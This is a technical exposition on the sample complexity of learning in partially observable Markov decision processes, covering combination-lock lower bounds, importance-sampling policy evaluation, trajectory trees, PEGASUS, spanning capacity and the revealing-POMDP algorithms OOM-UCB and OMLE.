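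To prove Proposition 1, Jin and colleagues split each state of the lock into two copies, giving good states g₁ and g₂ and bad states b₁ and b₂. The actions decide between good and bad as before, but a fair coin picks the copy at every step. Before the last step, the sensor reports the number of the copy:

| | g₁ | g₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

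At the last step it reports good or bad instead. The sensor is noiseless throughout, but until the end it measures something irrelevant. Every sequence of H − 1 readings has probability 1/2^(H−1), whatever the agent does and however the episode ends. (Both singular values of this matrix are in fact √2 and not 1, but the argument only needs them to be well above zero.)

Neither singular value of Z is close to zero, but Z has only two of them because it has two rows. They don't reflect the directions that Z maps to zero, which must exist because there are four states and only two observations. One such direction is the difference between an even split over the good states and an even split over the bad states, which is the distinction the agent needs.

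For Proposition 2, Jin and colleagues replace u₂ by a random draw from four new symbols. The POMDP now has five observations for four states, but the new symbols add no information. The columns for g₁ and b₁ are still identical, as are those for g₂ and b₂. The matrix has four singular values because it has four columns, and two of those values are zero.

Therefore, neither the number of observations nor a singular value that omits some directions is a reliable test of a sensor. Jin and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring S ≤ O and a smallest singular value of at least some α > 0, and they prove that polynomially many episodes are then enough.

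### Memoryless policies do not escape the bound

An earlier lower bound in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) shows that considering only memoryless policies does not make learning easier, even though the agent has far fewer candidates to compare.

In their lock the last action counts too, so there are A^H sequences. The reward is also random: the right sequence pays 1 with probability ½ + ε and every other sequence pays 1 with probability ½, so a single success doesn't identify the combination. They prove that for any ε below √(1/8), about 0.35, and any algorithm, there is a lock in which the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at most 2/3 if it plays no more than

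cA^H/ε² episodes,

where c is a positive constant.

The proof compares each lock with a dummy environment in which every sequence is rewarded with probability ½. Trying the right sequence once adds at most 4ε² to the KL divergence between the two, and trying any other sequence adds nothing. But T episodes allow only T/A^H tries per sequence on average, so for most locks the evidence stays weak until T is on the order of A^H/ε². The calculation gives c = 1/72. For a lock with 20 binary actions and ε = 0.1, an algorithm needs more than 1.4 million episodes to succeed with probability above 2/3.

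The observation in this lock only indicates the step number, so a memoryless policy amounts to a fixed sequence of H actions. There are A^H such policies, and each is the best one for exactly one combination. Giving up memory removes only policies that were of no use in the lock anyway. (A number of episodes of order A^H, up to smaller factors, is also enough to find the best memoryless policy in any POMDP.)

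The result also shows how different this problem is from supervised learning, where the number of examples needed typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. For 2²⁰ candidates, the natural logarithm is about 14. A labelled example can test every rule at once because each rule makes a prediction about it, whereas an episode in the lock tests only one sequence.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider giving the agent a list of functions that predict future reward from the history, with a guarantee that one of them is correct. In their construction, the list has one function for each combination, which predicts ½ + ε while the actions so far match that combination and ½ once they don't. Choosing the correct function is therefore the same problem as finding the correct combination.

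They do obtain a polynomial bound by combining the two ideas and assuming deterministic transitions. Under these assumptions, the correct function must predict each action's value from the current observation alone. The lock violates this condition because the same observation occurs in the good state, where the right action is worth ½ + ε, and in the bad state, where it is worth ½.

### A shortage of information

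The lower bound for the lock does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ PSPACE, unlike most of the hardness results for planning. It holds however long the agent computes between episodes and however much it stores. If P equaled PSPACE, an agent could compute an optimal policy from a model in polynomial time, but an agent without the model would still need just as many episodes on the lock.

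A combination of 20 binary actions contains 20 bits of information. When the state is hidden, the first episode will almost certainly fail, so its outcome provides only about 0.00002 bits on average. When the state is visible, the agent learns two steps of the combination, or 2 bits, in a typical early episode.

The two difficulties can also occur separately. In the POMDPs built from logical formulas, the agent has the complete model, but computing the best policy is hard. In the lock, the policy is trivial to compute once the agent has the model. Ron and Rubinfeld describe an early example from game theory, in which a player repeatedly faces an opponent whose strategy is a finite automaton. A player who knows the automaton can find a best strategy efficiently by dynamic programming. Fortnow and Whang used Angluin's lock to show that the same task is hard in general for a player who doesn't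 know the automaton.

A simulator that the agent can start in any state would remove the difficulty. The agent could start the 21-step lock in the good state at step 20, try one action and see whether the reward follows. Once it knew the last action of the combination, it could start in the good state at step 19, try an action there and follow it with the known one. Working backwards like this would take at most 20 runs in total. In ordinary episodes, the agent can reach the good state at step 20 only by taking the first 19 actions of the combination.

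### The objection that locks are pathological

Liu and colleagues call these POMDPs pathological, as does *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*. The objection has some force, because many real tasks show signs of progress or failure long before the end. Liu and colleagues mention poker, StarCraft and some robotics problems, where learning systems have succeeded even though part of the state is hidden. Langford similarly argues that lower bounds for visible states, taken at face value, rule out solving really big problems that people solve every day, so the theory needs more or different assumptions.

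The lock rules out an algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for every POMDP, but it doesn't show how common hard cases are. For automata, there is evidence that hard cases are not typical. In *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) give efficient learning algorithms for automata in which an adversary chooses the transitions but the outputs of the states are assigned at random. Random outputs would remove the difficulty of a lock, because the good and bad states would soon produce different readings.

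Occasional feedback can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. If the 20-action lock confirmed each correct block of five actions, the agent could solve the blocks one after another. Each block has 32 possible sequences, so at most 125 episodes would be enough. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern in simulated locks, where the number of episodes grows exponentially with the longest gap between such confirmations, or landmarks, rather than with the lock's full length. When some landmarks are missing, neighbouring blocks merge and the number rises towards that of the plain lock.

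However, an agent may not be able to tell which kind of environment it is in. Ron and Rubinfeld give an algorithm that learns any automaton in time polynomial in its cover time, the length of random walk that has at least an even chance of visiting every state. But the algorithm needs an upper bound on the cover time, because a learner cannot efficiently distinguish a lock from an automaton with only one state. Rewards pose the same problem. If an agent makes 100,000 different attempts at the 20-action lock, all of them will fail about 90% of the time, and its records will then look the same as if the environment had no reward at all.

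Nor does the difficulty disappear as soon as the sensor is slightly informative. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) describes a lock, based on one by Liu and colleagues, whose sensor shows the state with probability α before the last step and is otherwise blank. If α is 0.01, the agent can play the part of the combination it knows, add one guess, and repeat this until the sensor happens to show the state right after the guess. That takes 100 episodes per step on average, or about 2,000 for the 20-action lock. If α is 0.00001, the same method takes about two million episodes, and trying every sequence is quicker. Liu and colleagues prove that, for sensors of this kind, any algorithm needs on the order of

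min{1/(αH), A^(H−1)} episodes

to find a ½-optimal policy with probability 1/6 or more. For a fixed α this minimum stops growing exponentially with the horizon, but it can be made as large as A^(H−1) by making α small enough.

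## Estimating policy values from trials

Although finding a good policy for the combination lock is hard, finding out how good a given policy is takes little data. The agent runs the policy for n episodes and averages the total rewards, which is called Monte Carlo evaluation. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the average V̂(π):

Pr(|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

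Setting the right-hand side to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that is 185 episodes.

This number doesn't depend on the horizon, on the number of states or on whether the agent can see them. The argument only requires the episodes to be independent and the total reward to be bounded. (If each step pays up to 1, so that the total can reach H, the same absolute error takes H² times as many episodes.)

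### Comparing many policies

Learning requires comparing policies. Let Π be the class of policies to compare, and suppose that the estimated value of every policy in Π is within ε of its true value. The policy with the highest estimate then has a true value within 2ε of the best in Π, since its value may be overestimated by up to ε and the best policy's value underestimated by up to ε. A guarantee that holds for all policies in a class at once is called uniform convergence.

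If each episode has ten actions, with two choices for each action and two possible observations, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic memoryless policies. For all the estimates to be accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence overall, the chance of a larger error for each policy must be at most 0.05/2²⁰. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 878 episodes per policy, or about 920 million in total if the agent runs each policy separately.

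So many episodes are needed mostly because each one is used to evaluate only one policy. If every episode could be used to evaluate all the policies, 878 episodes would be enough in total, because the number of policies enters the formula only through its logarithm. But an episode is hard to reuse, unlike a labelled example in supervised learning, because another policy might have chosen a different action at the first step, and the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

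### Reweighting episodes

Importance sampling makes some reuse possible. The agent collects episodes with a sampling policy π′ and gives each one a weight that corrects for the difference between π′ and the policy π it wants to evaluate. For a complete episode τ = (o₁, a₁, …, o_H, a_H), the probability under π is

Pr(τ | π) = E(τ) · π(a₁ | τ₁) · π(a₂ | τ₂) ⋯ π(a_H | τ_H).

The factor E(τ) collects everything that depends on the environment. It multiplies the probabilities from μ, T and Z along one path of hidden states, then adds up the results over all possible paths. The agent cannot compute E(τ) without the model, but the same factor appears in Pr(τ | π′). It therefore cancels in the ratio

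w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π′) = Πₕ π(aₕ | τₕ) / π′(aₕ | τₕ),

which contains only the two policies' own action probabilities. Writing R(τ) for the total reward,

V(π) = Σ_τ R(τ) Pr(τ | π) = Σ_τ R(τ) w(τ) Pr(τ | π′).

The average of w(τ)R(τ) over episodes from π′ is thus an unbiased estimate of V(π), as long as π′ has some chance of taking any action that π might take. Peshkin and Mukherjee (2001) give this argument for POMDPs in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*. Hidden state does not affect the argument, because both policies' choices depend on the state only through the history.

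If π′ chooses among the A actions uniformly at random and π is deterministic, the weight is A^H when every action matches the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. In the tiger problem with three actions per episode, a random agent follows the plan "listen twice, open a door if the readings agree, otherwise listen again" in one episode out of 27. Those episodes get a weight of 27, and the others get 0. An episode in which the agent listens three times and the first two readings disagree also counts towards the policy of always listening, so the two estimates share some data.

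Large weights make the estimate noisy. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the average of w² R² is at most A^H, because w² equals A^H · w and w averages 1. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account as well as the range, then shows that on the order of

A^H log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes

are enough to estimate every policy in a finite class to within ε. Hoeffding's inequality considers only the range of the weighted returns and would give A^(2H). Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, describe this method as the classical way to learn without assumptions about the environment.

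Kearns and colleagues had earlier analysed a close relative in their work on reusable trajectories. For each policy, they average the returns of the random episodes that match it, and each such episode has the same distribution as one produced by the policy itself. With two actions, their theorem requires

2^(H+3) ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes.

For the class of 2²⁰ memoryless policies, this is about 14 million, compared with 920 million for running each policy separately. The reduction depends on the class being much larger than A^H, which is 1,024 here. In a lock with 20 binary actions and one policy per action sequence, |Π| equals A^H, and trying the sequences one at a time takes fewer trials.

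Peshkin and Mukherjee also cover infinite classes of randomised policies. They assume two actions and that every policy gives each action a probability of at least c at every step. No policy can then choose an action with probability above 1 − c, so the weights under uniform sampling are at most 2^H(1 − c)^H. For 20 steps and c = 0.1, the largest weight falls from about a million to about 127,000. Their bound on the number of episodes, for total rewards up to 1, is of order

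2^H (1 − c)^H (K + log(1/δ))/ε,

where K is the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class.

The factor 1/ε should be 1/ε². The slower growth, which Peshkin and Mukherjee present as an improvement on Kearns and colleagues, comes from a mistake in their proof. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of a single episode, but they insert the variance of an average of N episodes and so divide by N twice. Even estimating the bias of a coin to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The mistake doesn't affect the exponential factor.

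Sampling from a set of policies can be a better way to collect data than choosing actions uniformly. If the agent picks one of n policies uniformly at random for each episode, every history is at least 1/n as likely as it would be under any one of those policies, so no weight exceeds n. For policy classes that vary smoothly with a limited number of parameters, Peshkin and Mukherjee argue that a suitable sampling policy keeps the weights below a polynomial in H. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for the lock, because the class there has a separate policy for each of the A^H action sequences.

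Sampling from another policy can give a more accurate estimate than running π, for example when π rarely reaches the part of the environment that gives rewards. In principle, a single episode would be enough if the sampling distribution produced each history τ with probability R(τ) Pr(τ | π)/V(π), because every weighted return would then equal V(π). But choosing that distribution requires already knowing V(π).

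### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Taking uniformly random actions and applying importance sampling solves the learning problem in any POMDP with about A^H episodes. On the lock studied by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, any algorithm needs at least a constant times A^H/ε² episodes. The upper bound has an extra factor of log(|Π|/δ), which is only polynomial for deterministic memoryless policies because their log |Π| is OH log A. Therefore, neither choosing actions more cleverly nor extracting more from each episode can reduce the exponential dependence on H in every POMDP.

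The match is less close for the class of all history-dependent policies. A deterministic policy in this class must specify an action for every sequence of observations, so log |Π| grows roughly as O^H log A. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ such policies, and the formula of Kearns and colleagues gives about 1.2 billion episodes for an error of 0.1. That is still far smaller than the number of policies, but the growth of log |Π| adds a second exponential factor to the bound.

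### Trajectory trees

With a simulator that can start in any state, a planner can record what happens under every sequence of actions. Kearns and colleagues organise these records into trajectory trees. To build one:

1. Draw a starting state and an observation, and place them at the root.
2. For each action, call the simulator once from that state. Attach the resulting state, observation and reward as a child.
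3. Repeat this for every new child until the tree is H actions deep.

Every deterministic policy then follows one path through the tree. At each node, the planner gives the policy the observations and actions so far, but not the hidden state, and moves to the child for the action the policy chooses. The rewards along the path add up to the policy's return on that tree. A randomised policy follows each path with some probability, and its return is the average over paths, weighted by those probabilities.

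The path that any one policy follows through the tree has the same distribution as an ordinary episode. The order of the simulator calls does not affect the distribution of the finished tree, so the planner could generate that policy's path first and fill in the rest afterwards. Each tree therefore provides one fair trial of every policy in the class.

Two policies may share part of a path, so their returns on the same tree are not independent. The argument still holds because it only requires each policy's returns to be independent across trees. Adding up the policies' chances of error gives a valid bound on the chance of any error, even when the errors are related. For the class of 2²⁰ memoryless policies, 878 trees are enough, the same number as if each episode could be used to evaluate every policy.

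When the class is infinite, the logarithm of the number of policies is infinite too, so Kearns and colleagues measure the class's size by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. With two actions, this is the size d of the largest set of histories on which policies in the class can produce all 2^d combinations of actions. If the class consists of rules that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters.

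The VC dimension limits how many different ways the policies can behave on a given set of trees. On k histories, a class of dimension d can produce at most (ek/d)^d combinations of actions. A set of m trees contains about m · 2^H histories, so the number of different behaviours is at most about

(em · 2^H/d)^d.

The logarithm of this number grows as dH, apart from smaller terms. For returns between 0 and 1, Kearns and colleagues obtain a bound of order

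(Hd + log(1/δ))/ε² trees.

The number of trees needed grows linearly with the complexity of the policy class and with the horizon H. It doesn't depend on the number of hidden states, which may be infinite. But building the trees takes computation exponential in the horizon, since each tree has on the order of 2^H nodes with two actions, or A^H with A actions.

The planner can avoid building complete trees by adding nodes only when a candidate policy reaches them. A local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the current policy, needs at most mH simulator calls to evaluate each candidate. Kearns and colleagues also describe a version that follows the gradient of the estimated value. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best policy. If only one leaf of the tree gives a reward, as in the lock, the gradient can be exponentially small. Kearns and colleagues recommend the gradient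 method for problems with many intermediate rewards, or for improving a policy that is already good.

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, instead gives algorithms whose sample complexity is polynomial in the horizon but whose guarantees are more restricted.

### Fixing the simulator's random numbers

A computer simulator usually draws its random outcomes from a random number generator. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) replaces each tree with a short list of such random numbers. It assumes a deterministic simulator g(s, a, p) that returns a next state for each state s, action a and number p. When p is uniform between 0 and 1, the next state has the right distribution.

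The planner draws m scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers for the H steps. It then runs every candidate policy on the same scenarios and averages each policy's returns. In the tiger problem, the simulator could report the correct side whenever the random number for that step is at most 0.85. Suppose a scenario places the tiger on the left and begins with the numbers 0.30 and 0.91. Any policy that listens in the first two steps will receive "left" and then "right" in that scenario. Differences between two policies' estimated values therefore come from their actions and not from luckier draws.

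A scenario serves the same purpose as a complete trajectory tree but takes up far less space. All branches at the same depth of a scenario use the same random number, whereas those in a tree use independent ones. Any single policy follows only one branch, so its returns are still independent between scenarios, and the earlier proof still applies.

| Method | What it requires | Cost for 2²⁰ memoryless policies, ten binary actions |
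|---|---|---|
| Running each policy separately | Episodes | About 920 million episodes |
| Random actions | Episodes | About 14 million episodes |
| Trajectory trees | Simulator that starts in any state | 878 trees, about 1.8 million calls |
| PEGASUS | Simulator with fixed random numbers | 878 scenarios, 8,780 calls per policy tried |

(All four rows are for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence and returns between 0 and 1.)

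With finitely many actions and a policy class of bounded VC dimension, Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios is polynomial in the VC dimension, 1/ε and the effective horizon, however large the state space is. (They weight later rewards less, so the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before.)

Problems with infinitely many actions require further conditions, even when the policy class is very simple. Ng and Jordan give an example in which each policy always takes the same action, and every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simulator, each action has its own set of random numbers that produce −1, and each set has a total length of ½. The sets vary enough that, for any finite list of scenarios, some action's set contains none of the numbers drawn. That action appears to be worth 1, although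 its true value is 0.

Their polynomial bound for this case relies on assumptions about how the policies and the simulator behave together. Under any of the policies, the next state must change smoothly and at a bounded rate with the current state and the random numbers. The family of possible next-state functions must have a bounded pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical outputs, and the reward must change smoothly with the state. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

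How a simulator uses its random numbers can affect the results even when the environment stays the same. Ng and Jordan tested this on a small grid with eight possible observations, trying all 65,536 memoryless policies on each set of scenarios. The method found good policies with few scenarios. When they scrambled the random numbers before the simulator used them, every transition probability stayed essentially the same, but the method found somewhat worse policies.

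In a harder test with continuous actions, they used 30 scenarios to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. Across ten runs of the method, the median distance ridden was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres. The goal has a radius of ten metres, so a ride can be slightly shorter than a kilometre. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported about seven kilometres, because its policies often took very indirect routes. However, the test gave extra rewards for progress towards the goal, so the search received frequent feedback.

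The polynomial bound applies to the number of scenarios, not the number of simulator calls needed to search the policies. The basic combination lock has no randomness, so one scenario is enough to evaluate every sequence exactly. But a search that can only run complete sequences is no quicker than learning from episodes. The method also depends on controlling the random numbers, which is rarely possible outside a computer. Ng and Jordan note that even a physical simulation that can be reset to any state does not readily provide this control.

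### Policy classes that are learnable in any environment

The A^H bound covers the worst possible policy class, but some classes are much easier to learn. Jia and colleagues ask which classes an agent can learn without any assumption about the environment. The agent only has to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the class, even if that best policy is far from optimal. They study MDPs with visible states and possibly enormous state spaces. A POMDP becomes such an MDP when the whole history is treated as the state, so their guarantees for learning from episodes also apply to problems with hidden state.

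In the worst case, the number of samples is at least of order

min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε²,

even with a simulator. Three simple strategies nearly achieve this minimum: taking random actions, running each policy separately, and learning the transition table for all the states. (When histories are the states, S is the number of possible histories, and the third strategy is rarely useful.)

For many policy classes, the minimum is much larger than necessary. Suppose there are two actions, and each policy takes action 1 in one state and action 0 everywhere else. A large state space allows many such policies. But in any episode, a policy takes action 1 at most once, so only H + 1 action sequences are possible. For 20 steps, that is 21 sequences instead of about a million.

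Jia and colleagues measure this with the spanning capacity C(Π), the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. It is never more than A^H, |Π| or SA. In the example with one exceptional state per policy, it is H + 1, and with up to ℓ exceptional states it grows as H^ℓ.

With a simulator, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples almost exactly. Jia and colleagues prove a lower bound of order C(Π) log(1/δ)/ε² and an upper bound of order

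H · C(Π) log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

The upper bound again uses trajectory trees. The planner omits every branch that no policy in Π would take, so each tree has at most H · C(Π) nodes. The lower bound uses a problem with a reward hidden at one of the C(Π) places the policies can reach, so finding it requires searching all of them.

A small spanning capacity is not enough when the agent has only episodes. Jia and colleagues show this with an environment that picks one of 2^(2H) combination locks at random for each episode. In a small fraction of the locks, of order ε, the best policy earns an average of ¾, and everything else earns ½. The agent sees the state but almost never meets the same lock twice, so it can't return to a lock to correct a mistake. The states also carry no visible sign of whether the agent has already gone wrong. For any fixed ℓ of at least 2, there is a class whose spanning capacity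 is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) but which requires at least of order

min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)} episodes.

Since ℓ can be arbitrarily large, no single polynomial in the spanning capacity, H and 1/ε bounds the number of samples needed for every policy class. A simulator would remove this obstacle by letting the agent return to the same lock.

Jia and colleagues recover a polynomial bound by adding what they call the sunflower property. There must be a small core of K policies such that each policy in Π behaves like some member of the core unless it passes through one of at most D special states, which may differ from policy to policy. The agent collects data by running policies from the core, and uses importance sampling to evaluate the parts of other policies that match. It handles the special states separately by finding out which ones are likely to be reached and collecting more data from there.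 Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is

(1/ε² + HD⁶C(Π)/ε⁴) · K² log(|Π|/δ).

The class with one exceptional state per policy has this property with K = H + 1 and D = 1. Its core contains the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each step, the policy that takes action 1 at that step only. The sunflower property alone isn't enough either, since some classes with it have a spanning capacity of 2^H.

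It is not clear whether spanning capacity alone guarantees a bound weaker than polynomial. In the thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gene Li asks whether the number of episodes can always be kept to 1/ε raised to a power of order log C(Π), times polynomial factors. According to an unsigned note, *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, this was still open in March 2026.

### Trajectory trees inside an estimated model

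An agent can also use the certainty-equivalence method, which estimates the model from the agent's data and then plans as if the estimate were correct. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) shows that in fully observed MDPs, the method amounts to averaging over a huge number of implicit trajectory trees.

They assume a simulator that provides N sampled next states for every combination of state, action and step. Choosing one sample for each combination gives a deterministic environment, which they call a world. Like a trajectory tree, a world fixes the outcome of every action, so it can be used to evaluate any policy. With two states, two actions, three steps and N = 3, there are 12 combinations and 3¹² = 531,441 worlds. A policy's average value over all these worlds exactly equals its value in the estimated model.

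Many of the worlds share samples, so the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the average. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues divide the worlds into batches of N so that no two worlds in a batch share a sample. Within a batch, the values of a given policy are independent, as they are on separate trees. The average over all worlds is the average of the batch averages, and a less familiar version of Hoeffding's inequality gives it the same error bound as a single batch.

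One batch would be enough to estimate the values, but finding the best policy for that batch is difficult. The agent's history may reveal which of the N worlds it is in, so a policy that uses the history can do better than one that uses only the current state and step. Averaging over all the worlds avoids this problem by producing an ordinary MDP, which the planner can solve by working backwards from the last step.

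With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total number of samples is of order

(SAH³/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + SH log A).

When δ is very small, the first term in the brackets dominates. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for that case, and their upper bound improves on the previous one for this method by a factor of H.

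## Observations that reveal the state, and algorithms that use them

The methods for comparing policies use little from each episode besides its total reward. The observations also carry information about how the environment works. If they carry enough, an agent can find a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of episodes.

### How much an observation reveals

A POMDP with S states is α-revealing if, at every step h, the S-th largest singular value of the emission matrix Zₕ is at least α > 0. This is the smallest singular value, so if two beliefs differ by a vector x, the observation distributions they induce differ by at least α times the length of x. The condition requires at least as many observations as states. It agrees with γ-observability up to factors of √S and √O.

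Suppose the tiger sensor is correct with probability q. Its emission matrix has rows (q, 1 − q) and (1 − q, q), and its singular values are 1 and |2q − 1|, so α = |2q − 1|. To see what this number does, suppose that the tiger is on the left in an unknown fraction p of episodes. The agent hears "left" in a fraction f of them, where on average f = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p. Solving for p gives

p = (f − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1),

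so any error in f grows by a factor of 1/α.

| Sensor accuracy | α | Error in p if f is off by 0.01 | Readings needed, compared with a perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.014 | 2 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.033 | 11 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | no estimate possible | no number is enough |

The last column is for p near ½. A sensor that is wrong 85% of the time also has α = 0.7, because an agent that knows this can reverse the readings.

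Liu and colleagues prove that Z has rank S exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common predict different observations. The revealing condition is a robust version of this requirement. Like γ-observability, it requires more than that every pair of states look different. For example, if a lamp shows red with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three states, each pair looks different, but the middle state predicts the same readings as an even mixture of the other two.

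With three states and only two possible values for each reading, a single reading can never meet the condition, but two readings in a row can. If the state stays the same between readings, the middle state shows red twice with probability 0.25, while the even mixture of the other two does so with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

The m-step condition uses such sequences. Let Mₕ be the matrix with a column for each state and a row for each combination of m observations and the m − 1 actions between them. Its entries are

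Pr(oₕ, …, oₕ₊ₘ₋₁ | sₕ = s, aₕ, …, aₕ₊ₘ₋₂).

A POMDP is m-step α-revealing if the S-th largest singular value of Mₕ is at least α for every h up to H − m + 1. In the lamp example with a single action, α ≈ 0.24 for m = 2. Mₕ has OᵐAᵐ⁻¹ rows, so a window of order log S is long enough for it to have more rows than states.

The revealing condition allows some actions to be uninformative. If there are at least as many observation sequences as states, the condition needs only one sequence of m − 1 actions that separates the states, and this sequence may differ from step to step. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose whether to measure the state. When the reward depends only on the observed state, such a problem is always 2-step revealing with α = 1, even if the agent sees nothing unless it measures.

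The combination lock also satisfies the condition with α = 1, but only for m = H. The good and bad states at the first step lead to different observations only under the correct action sequence, and only at the last step. Any guarantee for m-step revealing problems must therefore allow the number of episodes to grow exponentially with m.

### Predicting observations without the hidden states

The environment's contribution to the probability of an episode, the factor E(τ) in importance sampling, can be written as a product of matrices. Write Tₕ(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a column for each current state, and Dₕ(o) for the diagonal matrix with entries Zₕ(o | s). Then

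Pr(o₁, …, o_H | a₁, …, a_{H−1}) = 1ᵀ D_H(o_H) T_{H−1}(a_{H−1}) D_{H−1}(o_{H−1}) ⋯ T₁(a₁) D₁(o₁) μ.

The rightmost product, D₁(o₁)μ, lists the probabilities of starting in each state and seeing o₁. The next matrix to the left moves the state forward, the one after that accounts for o₂, and so on. The row of ones, 1ᵀ, adds up the entries of the resulting vector.

If the POMDP is α-revealing, each Zₕ has a left inverse Zₕ⁺, which satisfies Zₕ⁺Zₕ = I. Inserting Zₕ⁺Zₕ to the right of each Dₕ(oₕ) changes nothing, but it allows the product to be grouped differently. Define the observable operators and the starting vector

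Bₕ(a, o) = Zₕ₊₁ Tₕ(a) Dₕ(o) Zₕ⁺ and v₀ = Z₁μ.

The probability becomes

e(o_H)ᵀ B_{H−1}(a_{H−1}, o_{H−1}) ⋯ B₁(a₁, o₁) v₀,

where e(o_H)ᵀ picks out the entry for o_H. Every vector in this calculation now describes observations. The entries of v₀ are the probabilities of the first observation. After multiplication by B₁(a₁, o₁), they are the probabilities of seeing o₁ and then each possible second observation, given a₁.

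In the tiger problem, the operator for listening and hearing "left" has rows (0.8725, −0.1275) and (0.1275, 0.1275). Multiplying it by v₀ = (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.3725, 0.1275), the probabilities of hearing "left, left" and "left, right". Although such products are probabilities, the operator's entries need not be, as the negative entry −0.1275 shows.

An agent that has the operators can predict the observations under any policy, and since the reward depends on the observations, it can also compute the policy's value. It doesn't have to work out which hidden state is which. Swapping the names of the two tiger positions changes Z but leaves every operator the same. The agent also doesn't have to learn about states it can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues point out that the revealing condition is too weak to recover μ, T and Z, since no amount of exploration provides much data about such states.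 Errors about these states affect the operators only in a direction that matters in very few episodes.

### OOM-UCB: matching counts

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, called OOM-UCB (observable operator model with upper confidence bound), estimates the operators from triples of successive observations. Fix a step h, an action ã at step h − 1 and an action a at step h. Let P be the matrix of joint probabilities of oₕ (rows) and oₕ₋₁ (columns), and let Q(o) be the matrix of joint probabilities of oₕ₊₁ and oₕ₋₁ together with the event oₕ = o. Then

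Bₕ(a, o) P = Q(o).

This holds for any distribution of the hidden state at step h − 1, so the agent can reach that step with any policy. If the agent keeps listening for the tiger, P has 0.3725 on the diagonal and 0.1275 elsewhere. The top left entry of the product is the probability of hearing "left" three times, which is 0.8725 × 0.3725 − 0.1275 × 0.1275 ≈ 0.309.

The agent can estimate P and Q by counting, but it generally can't solve for B. P has rank at most S, which may be less than O, and rarely visited states make it nearly singular. Instead the agent keeps every model that is consistent with the counts:

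1. Start with the set of all α-revealing models of the right size.
2. Find the policy πₖ that has the highest value under any model in the set.
3. For every step h and every pair of actions ã and a, run one episode that follows πₖ up to step h − 2 and then takes ã and a. Add the three observations around these actions to the counts.
4. Keep the α-revealing models whose operators satisfy Bₕ(a, o)P ≈ Q(o) on the counts, and whose v₀ matches the frequencies of the first observation. After k rounds, the allowed discrepancy per episode is of order 1/√k.
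5. After K rounds, return one of the policies π₁, …, π_K at random.

Choosing the best policy under the most favourable remaining model is called optimism. Like the bonuses in UCBVI, it sends the agent to parts of the environment that might be good and that it doesn't yet know well.

Jin and colleagues prove that the returned policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 2/3 once K reaches

poly(H, S, A, O, 1/α)/ε².

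Each round uses about HA² episodes, so the total number of episodes is also polynomial. Repeating the procedure raises the probability of success to any desired level.

### OMLE: keeping every model that fits

OOM-UCB relies on the undercomplete structure, and it spends most of its episodes on actions that πₖ might not take. OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation), by Liu and colleagues, replaces the matrix equations with the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the recorded data. In the version for single-step revealing POMDPs, each round consists of one episode:

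1. Among the models still in the set, find the model θₖ and policy πₖ with the highest value.
2. Run πₖ for one episode and add the policy and the episode to the data.
3. Keep every α-revealing model whose log-likelihood on all the data so far is within β of the largest log-likelihood that any model achieves.

With β = 0 only the best-fitting models would remain, and bad luck in the data could exclude the true one. Liu and colleagues set β to a constant times

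H(S²A + SO) log(SAOHK) + log(K/δ),

which is roughly the number of entries in the transition and emission tables times a logarithm. With high probability the true model then stays in the set throughout.

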